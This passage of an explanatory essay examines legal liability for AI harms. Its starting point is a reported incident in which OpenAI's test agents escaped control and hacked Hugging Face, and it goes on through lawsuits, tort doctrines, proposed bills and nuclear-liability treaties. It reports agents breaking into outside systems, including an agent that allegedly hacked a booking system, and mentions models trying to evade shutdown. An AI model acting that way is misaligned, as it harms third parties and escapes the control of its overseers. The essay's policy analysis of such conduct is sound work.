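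The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without an injury. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. California cities and counties have used this doctrine to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes.

The fines may be trivial, depending on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, and the complaint says it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a judge treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two entities would owe a total of $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting each misleading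 communication as a violation.

A court order could matter more than the fines. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates. If the judge barred OpenAI from testing certain models until it could contain them, California would have a hard legal limit on testing, which its frontier-model law does not provide. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

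Others want a much broader order. In September Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. On 12 November a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Judges will probably be more willing to regulate one company's tests after a known accident than to stop an industry's research to prevent harm that may never happen.

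### What Hugging Face could claim

If Hugging Face sued, negligence would be the natural claim. Two years before the incident, van der Merwe and colleagues considered a hypothetical company that lost control of a harmful program during a test. They thought the company could plausibly be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions.

Hugging Face's lawyers could draw heavily on the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI left out safeguards when testing models it knew to be dangerous, ignored or missed earlier signs of trouble, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". To show fault, Hugging Face might not have to explain how the models worked. The law professor Anat Lior compares such cases to a driverless car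 that runs a red light, where a court can reasonably infer fault from the circumstances.

The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. American negligence law mainly protects people and their property, and someone who loses only money because of a stranger's carelessness usually cannot recover it. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost after a gas leak near Los Angeles. OpenAI could argue that the same rule covers Hugging Face's costs of investigating the break-in and securing its systems. Hugging Face would reply that its computers and data are property, and that the agents interfered with them.

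Computer-intrusion law doesn't have this problem, but it requires a guilty state of mind. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue someone who "intentionally" enters a computer without authorisation. No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the agents cannot be sued because they are not legal persons. The act also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the problem of intent at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

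LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. It also relies on a statute, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot blame its agents, but LASST still has to show that the company acted knowingly. Its case would be much stronger if it could show that staff knew the agents were reaching outside systems and let the tests continue.

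### Is testing a frontier model like storing explosives?

Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness or intent under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts would apply this rule to AI developers under current law if judges think the technology benefits society, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Victims would then have to rely on negligence claims, which Calo says can still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security.

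The case for strict liability is stronger for this kind of test than for AI in general. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much society gains from it. Few companies test models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, and a model that escaped could harm millions of people who have nothing to do with AI. A judge could call such tests abnormally dangerous without ruling on chatbots. Courts also tend not to hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable once it has been sold, but OpenAI was still running these models itself.

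It is harder to say whether care would have been enough. If OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by isolating its tests better, a court can decide the case under negligence law and has less need for strict liability. California says in its complaint that better safeguards were available, and the more convincing that claim is, the weaker the argument for strict liability. OpenAI's answer strengthens that argument, because if every leading laboratory has trouble controlling its agents, ordinary care may not make the tests safe.

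Calo is probably right about the courts, because they rarely add new activities to this category, but a legislature could. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would cover an agent that shut down a hospital's emergency room, but probably not the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Why product liability fits poorly

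Strict product liability applies to companies that put products on the market. OpenAI used these models in its own experiments, so it was more like a carmaker whose prototype crashes through a test-track fence and damages the house next door. The homeowner would normally sue over how the carmaker ran the test, because the prototype was not for sale.

Not having bought or used the product is less of a problem, because California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969, when its Supreme Court ruled for people hit by a car with a faulty drive shaft. But the tests for a defect are hard to apply to a company in Hugging Face's position. It had no expectations about how safe an unreleased model would be, and a warning in the instructions could not have helped it. Product liability, too, bars claims for purely financial loss.

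Hugging Face could not claim under the EU's new directive either, because only natural persons can. The directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

If a company has sold an agent, there are more people to sue. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The person who lost the place could blame the user, the company that built the agent or the developer of the underlying model. Lior thinks that frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

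### When the harm is larger than the company

Even if the law made OpenAI pay for all the harm its agents caused, the company could not pay more than it had. For example, if an AI company worth $50 billion ran a test with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and that harm occurred, the company could not cover it.

- Expected harm: $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion.
- Expected liability: $50 billion ÷ 1,000 = $50 million.

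Now suppose the company could remove the danger by spending $100 million on better containment. This would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, but the company's shareholders would lose money on it. They would save only $50 million in expected damages, because third parties bear the other $950 million of the expected harm.

A real company might be more careful than this, since its managers care about their reputations and do not want to hurt anyone. But a court might not make the company pay even the full $50 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit liability for very large accidents because they consider an enormous or open-ended bill unfair.

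### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a way to collect the missing $950 million. Because a company that causes a catastrophe will be bankrupt, Weil would have courts impose punitive damages after a small accident, when the company can still pay. The court would add these damages for the risk of a catastrophe if the accident came from the same kind of behaviour that could have led to one.

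Suppose the company's test has a 10% chance of causing such a near miss. To make the company expect to pay another $950 million, the court has to charge ten times that amount when a near miss happens:

$950 million ÷ 0.1 = $9.5 billion.

Before the test, the company now expects to pay $950 million for near misses and $50 million for a catastrophe. The $1 billion total equals the expected harm, so spending $100 million on containment becomes worthwhile. The company could also afford to pay the $9.5 billion.

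This would give victims a strong reason to sue. If a near miss cost Hugging Face $1 million, an ordinary award would barely justify a lawsuit, but a $9.5 billion award certainly would. Lawmakers who disliked such a windfall could send most of it to the state, as some states already do with part of a punitive award.

The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the right charge would be $950 million instead of $9.5 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two. A regulator writing a safety standard has to make similar guesses but can take more time and employ specialists.

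Near misses also have to be fairly common. If the test had only a 1% chance of causing one, the charge would be $95 billion, which is more than the company is worth. Some catastrophes might also happen without a smaller accident first.

A company that faced a $9.5 billion charge for every known near miss would also have a strong reason to hide them, so a regulator would need its own access to test records.

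### Would American courts allow it?

A charge of $9.5 billion is 9,500 times an actual loss of $1 million. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive award against Tesla over the Autopilot crash was less than five times the compensation.

The Court has sometimes looked at the harm that could have happened. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, a multiple of 526, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. Weil's charge looks very different if a court compares it with possible harm:

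| What the court compares the $9.5 billion with | Multiple |
|---|---|
| The actual loss of $1 million | 9,500 |
| The expected harm of $1 billion | 9.5 |
| The possible harm of $1 trillion | 0.0095 |

But the scheme in *TXO* threatened the claimant itself. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties to Hugging Face's lawsuit, and the Court held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A 1-in-1,000 danger is also much more remote than the losses in *TXO*.

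State law is another obstacle. California, for instance, allows punitive damages in most cases only after clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, whereas Weil would allow them even if nobody had been malicious or reckless. A legislature could change that rule but not the constitutional limit, so American courts would be unlikely to uphold the full charge. A government could instead require insurance or a pooled fund, as nuclear law does.

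### Five proposals for new law

The break-in gave new urgency to a debate that had already begun in Congress and the states. The proposals would do very different things for the next company in Hugging Face's position:

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Effect for a hacked company |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | No state is known to have adopted it | A product claim, if the court accepts that an unsold model is a product |
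| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduced in the Senate; not known to have passed | A claim without proof that the developer meant to hack anyone |
| CLAIM Act | Draft released in October | An easier claim against the developer |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Not known to have become law | None for a small loss, but a possible bar to claims after a catastrophe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in the House in July; not known to have passed | No compensation, but officials could stop the model |

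The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as a template for state legislators. The proposal would treat a frontier model as a product, even when a company supplies it as a service, and the developer as its manufacturer. The developer could not use the model's autonomous or unexpected behavior as a defense. Developers, distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm would be jointly and severally liable, and a developer could not shift the cost to its customers by contract.

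The bill might cover a test like OpenAI's, because it defines a deployer to include a company that runs a model for its own use. But courts would still decide whether a model is defective under existing product law, which mostly concerns things that companies sell. The bill could remove this doubt by stating that no sale is necessary.

The bill also reaches far beyond the state that adopts it. It would apply if the victim lived in the state, if people could use the model there, or if the developer regularly did business there. A Chinese developer could therefore be liable to a victim in Ohio, although an Ohio court would still need jurisdiction over the developer and the victim would have to find its assets. The business test probably goes too far, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that a state needs a significant connection to a claim before applying its own law. The test would let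 Nevada apply its law to an accident in Ohio just because the developer also had customers in Nevada.

Supporters argue that developers should pay because they control the design and hold the test results. The bill would make them keep those records for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. The main objection is that joint liability could make small companies pay for a foreign developer's mistake, as the AI LEAD Act could do to deployers.

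### The senators' push for liability

Republican senator Josh Hawley told the September hearing that AI companies should pay for what they break. By 1 October, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the federal hacking statute (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions. A user would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly.

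This would suit the Hugging Face case better than the present statute does, because the victim would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. Criminal penalties are harder to justify, because prison is a severe punishment for a developer that should have known about a danger but did not. The threat of prison could also discourage companies from building models that find security holes, and defenders need those models as much as attackers do.

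Other lawmakers were considering milder versions. In mid-September senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

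Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. The Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which controls its internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The White House preferred a voluntary approach, and the day before the hearing it announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments. President Trump called these "morally binding", but a moral obligation does not give a victim grounds to sue.

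### A shield for developers in Illinois

Illinois's SB 3444 would instead protect a frontier developer from liability for a "critical harm" if the developer had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) says that critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The bill covers models trained using more than $100 million of computing power, and would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law.

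OpenAI supported the bill in April, saying it focused on the most serious risks while letting people and businesses keep using the technology. A developer can also argue that no company can insure against unlimited claims, and that a clear list of duties is a better guide than a jury's verdict years later. The reports would give regulators information they might not otherwise get.

The shield would apply only to the largest disasters, where liability is already too weak. In the worked example, the company expects to pay $50 million for a risk that costs society $1 billion. If the company had published its reports and been careless but not reckless, SB 3444 would reduce that $50 million to zero. A shield would be easier to defend if the developer had to meet a strict safety standard to qualify, and if victims could claim from a fund instead.

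### Switching the model off

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a dangerous model. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to build the means to shut their models down and report certain incidents. Possible grounds for an order include a loss of control, an attempt by a model to evade shutdown, and conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

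Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He was still pressing for its provisions in September (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026).

Unlike a damages claim, a shutdown order is a hard legal limit and does not become weaker when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Officials could act after a near miss without waiting for Hugging Face to sue or asking a jury to put a dollar value on a catastrophe. Fines of up to $20 million a day would put pressure on a company that refused to comply. But an order works only if someone notices the danger in time, and OpenAI reportedly learned of the July break-in from its victim. An order would also do little about an open-weight model that people had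 already downloaded.

Foreign customers also have reason to worry, because a US government order could cut them off, as the export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 did. Politico reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The bill would be easier for other countries to accept if it required the government to notify foreign users whenever it safely could and to limit its order to the dangerous model or capability.

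## Nuclear liability treaties as a model for harm too large for one company

An order to shut down a dangerous model can prevent further harm, but it does not compensate people already hurt, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company responsible. Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover every loss from a reactor accident, and American companies were reluctant to build reactors without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. A group of mostly European states agreed on the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention, open to all countries, followed in 1963.

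### A contaminated farm across the border

Imagine that an accident at a French power station contaminates a dairy farm in Belgium. Both countries belong to the Paris Convention, so the farmer knows in advance whom to sue and where. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from a nuclear transport industry group, sets out the principles that the treaties share:

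- *Strict liability.* The farmer must show that the accident caused her loss, but not that anyone was careless.
- *One defendant.* Only the plant's operator is liable, so she cannot sue the company that made a faulty valve.
- *A minimum sum.* A state may cap the operator's liability, but not below the treaty's minimum. Germany, Japan and Switzerland have no cap.
- *Compulsory cover.* The operator must hold insurance or other financial security.
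- *One court.* French courts hear all the claims and must treat her like a French farmer.
- *Recognition.* Other members must enforce the French judgment.

Some of the treaties also provide public money once the operator's cover runs out.

The woman who damaged her liver after asking a foreign chatbot about painkillers might spend years arguing over which court should hear her case and which law applied. The treaties settle those questions before an accident happens. The Belgian farmer therefore has to sue in France under French law, but the operator's money is also there, so she may never need another country to enforce the judgment.

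Compulsory cover also works as a hard legal limit. It is generally a condition of the licence to run the plant, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021).

Lawyers call the single-defendant rule "channelling". Victims don't have to work out which of dozens of contractors was at fault, and insurers can put all their cover into one policy. But a careless supplier escapes liability, and Tran recounts that Germany and Austria contested the rule on similar grounds during the drafting of the Paris Convention. The Price-Anderson Act has a similar result, because several parties can be liable but the operator's cover pays for all of them.

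### How much the schemes guarantee

| Scheme | First layer | Money above it |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention, with the Brussels Supplementary Convention | At least €700 million from the operator | Up to €500 million from the plant's home state, then up to €300 million from all members |
| Vienna Convention, original version | At least $5 million, at the 1963 gold price | None |
| Vienna Convention, as revised in 1997 | At least 300 million SDR | None |
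| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | At least 300 million SDR, which the plant's home state must ensure is available | A fund that all members pay into |
| Price-Anderson Act | $500 million of insurance per site | Up to about $158 million per reactor from every reactor owner |

An SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and 300 million SDRs are worth roughly $400 million. The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, adopted in 1997, was meant to bring together countries inside and outside the older treaties. The United States, Canada, Japan and India belong to it. The convention reserves half of its common fund for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

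The American scheme guarantees far more than the treaties do. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US nuclear regulator, 95 reactors were in the pool in July 2025. If $158 million from each was not enough, their owners could owe another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor:

$500 million + 95 × ($158 million + $7.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion.

Plant owners pay everything above the first $500 million only after an accident, but they must pay even if it happened at someone else's plant, so each has a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. If the $16.3 billion ran out, Congress would have to consider further relief.

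The insurance worked well after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced money for living expenses to families who had left the area, and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available. But the accident released little radiation, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

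Raising the liability amounts in a treaty can take a long time. Members of the Paris Convention agreed in 2004 to raise operators' minimum liability from about €6 million to €700 million, but the change took effect only in 2022. The NEA attributes the delay partly to an EU requirement that its members ratify together, and partly to insurers' doubts about covering environmental repairs and injury claims made up to 30 years after an accident. In most member countries, insurers still don't cover the later injury claims, so operators need another form of security for them.

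### Chernobyl

The Soviet Union belonged to none of these treaties when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. Soon afterwards, the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* reported that experts saw little chance of other countries recovering damages. As they expected, the Soviet Union paid foreign victims nothing.

Other governments compensated their own people instead. In Germany, about 300,000 people claimed under a national law that requires the federal government to pay when victims cannot recover damages from a foreign operator. The British government paid hill farmers whose sales of contaminated sheep it had restricted.

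Soviet membership in the Vienna Convention would have changed little after the Chernobyl accident. The convention's minimum liability amount was tiny compared with the damage, and the treaty did not protect people in countries that belonged only to the Paris Convention, such as Germany. A protocol linking the two treaties followed in 1988. Russia's parliament ratified the Vienna Convention in 2005, 19 years after the accident, as the environmental group Bellona (2005) reported.

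### Fukushima

Japan's law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) strictly liable, without a cap, for the meltdowns at its Fukushima Daiichi plant after the tsunami of March 2011. The law had required TEPCO to hold only ¥120 billion of cover for the site. By 29 May 2026 TEPCO had paid almost a hundred times that amount, about ¥11.7 trillion (about $75 billion at 155 yen to the dollar), according to its own record, *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026). Roughly a third of the money went on decontaminating land and storing the waste.

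Nearly all the money came from the state first. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) lists ¥188.9 billion from a government indemnity contract and about ¥11.5 trillion in grants from the corporation in the title, which the government set up after the accident. A Japanese news report on a government audit, 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026), explains how the grants work:

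1. The state gives the corporation bonds, up to a limit of ¥15.4 trillion, that it can exchange for cash when TEPCO needs money.
2. The corporation passes the cash to TEPCO, which pays the victims.
3. Japan's nuclear operators together pay the corporation ¥194.6 billion a year. TEPCO's share is ¥67.5 billion, and it also owes a special contribution that has varied from nothing to ¥230 billion.
4. The corporation hands its profits to the treasury. It also owns TEPCO shares, which the government hopes it can sell at a gain of ¥4 trillion.

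The treasury had recovered about ¥3.6 trillion in payments for the years up to March 2025. The auditors calculate that it will recover the rest by fiscal 2050 if the official targets are met, but not until fiscal 2065 if TEPCO's special contribution and share price stay near their recent levels. Neither estimate includes the interest on the government's borrowing.

TEPCO therefore could not pay by itself, even though its liability was unlimited. Unlimited liability did let victims keep claiming after the compulsory cover ran out, while the state worked out how to recover the money from the industry. Victims still do not have to prove negligence. On 2 September 2026 an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to 103 people regardless of any negligence, but did not hold the government liable, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*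 (2026).

No treaty determined where foreign victims of the 2011 Fukushima accident should sue, because Japan joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation only in 2015. American sailors who had taken part in the relief effort sued TEPCO, the plant's operator, in California in 2012, and later added General Electric, which had designed reactors at the plant. Courts considered where the case belonged and whose law applied until 2020, when an appeals court upheld its dismissal. The court applied Japanese law to the claims against General Electric, and under that law only the operator is liable.

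### Four models for harm from AI

Tran compares nuclear liability with three other ways of handling harm that crosses borders. The one closest to ordinary compensation covered Covid vaccines supplied to poorer countries through Covax, an international programme. People with serious side effects could claim without proving fault, even in war zones and in countries with weak courts. Manufacturers could also deliver vaccines faster because they faced less risk of being sued around the world.

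A similar fund could help people injured by a foreign chatbot in countries with few lawyers or insurers. But vaccines protect the public, whereas companies develop most AI for profit. Tran warns that public backing could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the gains, and finds such backing easier to justify where a government helps develop or deploy the system.

The International Monetary Fund is the financial model. States cooperate quickly in a banking crisis because delay hurts all of them, and they might do the same if AI agents attacked several countries' power grids. This model is better suited to stopping a crisis than to compensating victims, such as a shopkeeper whose freezer failed in a blackout. Environmental agreements mostly show how cooperation can fail. When damage is slow and spread across many countries, each government has a reason to let the others pay,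 and Tran expects the same problem with gradual harms, such as those from biased systems.

Tran seems to think that strict liability, pooled funds, channelling and international risk-sharing might all be transferable to AI, probably in layers, but the paper does not design an institution or estimate what one would cost. Tran identifies several obstacles, including the difficulty of defining an "AI incident" and the rivalry between the United States and China. High compulsory insurance requirements could also exclude countries with small insurance markets.

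Defining the harm covered may be easier than proving its cause, at least for disasters. California's frontier-model law already defines a catastrophic risk by the number of casualties and a dollar amount, and a compensation scheme could use similar thresholds. Proving that AI caused the disaster would still be difficult. Instruments can detect a radioactive release and help trace it to a plant, but investigators cannot always tell from malicious code which model wrote it.

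### Who would be the operator?

A reactor stays in one place and one company holds its licence. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer testing an unreleased model on its own computers, as OpenAI was doing before the Hugging Face break-in. One company chooses the safeguards, keeps the records and can stop the test. A legislature could make that company strictly liable and forbid it to run the most dangerous tests without insurance.

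Channelling becomes less fair once other companies use the model. If a hospital connects a model to its drug pumps without any checks, a nuclear-style rule would make the developer pay for the hospital's carelessness. Making the hospital's software supplier pay instead could be worse for the victims because, as Tran points out, companies further down the chain are often too small to bear such a loss. For very large accidents, it is probably best to let victims claim from the developer, which could then recover money from a careless customer. For ordinary accidents, the existing rules already let victims sue either company.

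Nuclear operators remain liable when terrorists cause the accident, on the theory that they are best placed to protect their plants. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to pay if criminals stole its model and used it in an attack, which would give it a strong incentive to guard the model.

None of this works for an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied and changed, and whoever misuses a copy may be impossible to find. Britain handles a similar problem on its roads through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by a levy on insurers and compensates people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers. An AI fund could do the same for victims of untraceable models, but careful developers would have to help pay for the harm careless ones cause.

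### Do caps subsidise danger?

If an American reactor caused $75 billion in damage, as Fukushima has so far, the industry would pay about $16 billion. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $59 billion, so critics call the liability cap a subsidy. Bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay, but a cap can also protect a company that still has money. With liability capped at $1 billion, an AI developer worth $50 billion that caused a $20 billion disaster would owe only $1 billion, even though it could pay for all the damage.

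Defenders of caps reply that no insurer can promise to pay an unlimited sum. They can point to Britain, where the nuclear insurance pool grew from about €200 million in 2004 to €1.2 billion in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* (2021). That growth followed 20 years of talks with the government and operators about what the policies had to cover.

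An operator's liability can be insured without being capped, because the insurer only needs a limit on its own policy. Germany, Switzerland and Japan require operators to carry a fixed amount of cover and leave them liable for the rest. The better argument for a cap is that investors might otherwise stay away, as they did from American nuclear power in the 1950s. This argument is weak for frontier AI, because investors have already put enormous sums into it without a cap.

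A legislature could instead combine compulsory insurance with uncapped liability and a pool like the American one. To match the roughly $15 billion that reactor owners would contribute, six frontier developers would each have to promise to pay $2.5 billion after an accident at any of them. This would give them a reason to demand safer tests from one another, though they would also want to keep their methods secret from competitors.

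### What insurers will cover

In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London started offering policies against smaller AI risks, such as losses from a faulty chatbot that gives customers wrong information. Tran explains that such risks suit private insurance because the victims are easy to identify and the losses easy to count.

Other insurers were trying to limit their exposure. In November 2025 the press reported that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

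Insurers mainly fear that many customers will claim at once. Restaurant fires are mostly independent of one another, but a fault in a popular AI model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. Insurers also have few past accidents from which to estimate the cost.

Ordinary American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the NRC explains that this is because the Price-Anderson scheme covers those accidents. No such scheme covers the harms that the new AI exclusions leave out. A small company whose insurer adopts one of these exclusions may therefore have no cover for those harms, and its victims may be unable to collect. In a November 2025 article that Tran cites, Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, called on governments to make AI companies buy nuclear-style insurance.

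### Proof of insurance as a condition of sale

A worldwide treaty on AI liability looks unlikely while the United States and China are competing intensely. China has not joined the nuclear treaties, although WNTI says Chinese law follows similar principles.

The rules for oil shipping show one way to start with fewer countries. Under a 1992 treaty, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have a certificate of insurance against spills. Member states must demand the certificate from any such tanker that uses their ports, even if its own country has not joined. They accept certificates issued by other members, much as many countries accept one another's vehicle approvals.

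A group of states could similarly require developers to show proof of insurance before selling a frontier model there. A company in Hangzhou that wanted customers in Italy would then need insurance that Italian victims could claim against without help from a Chinese court. The insurer would also have a reason to examine the company's safeguards before insuring it. But a developer that only published its model files and sold nothing in those countries could ignore the requirement.
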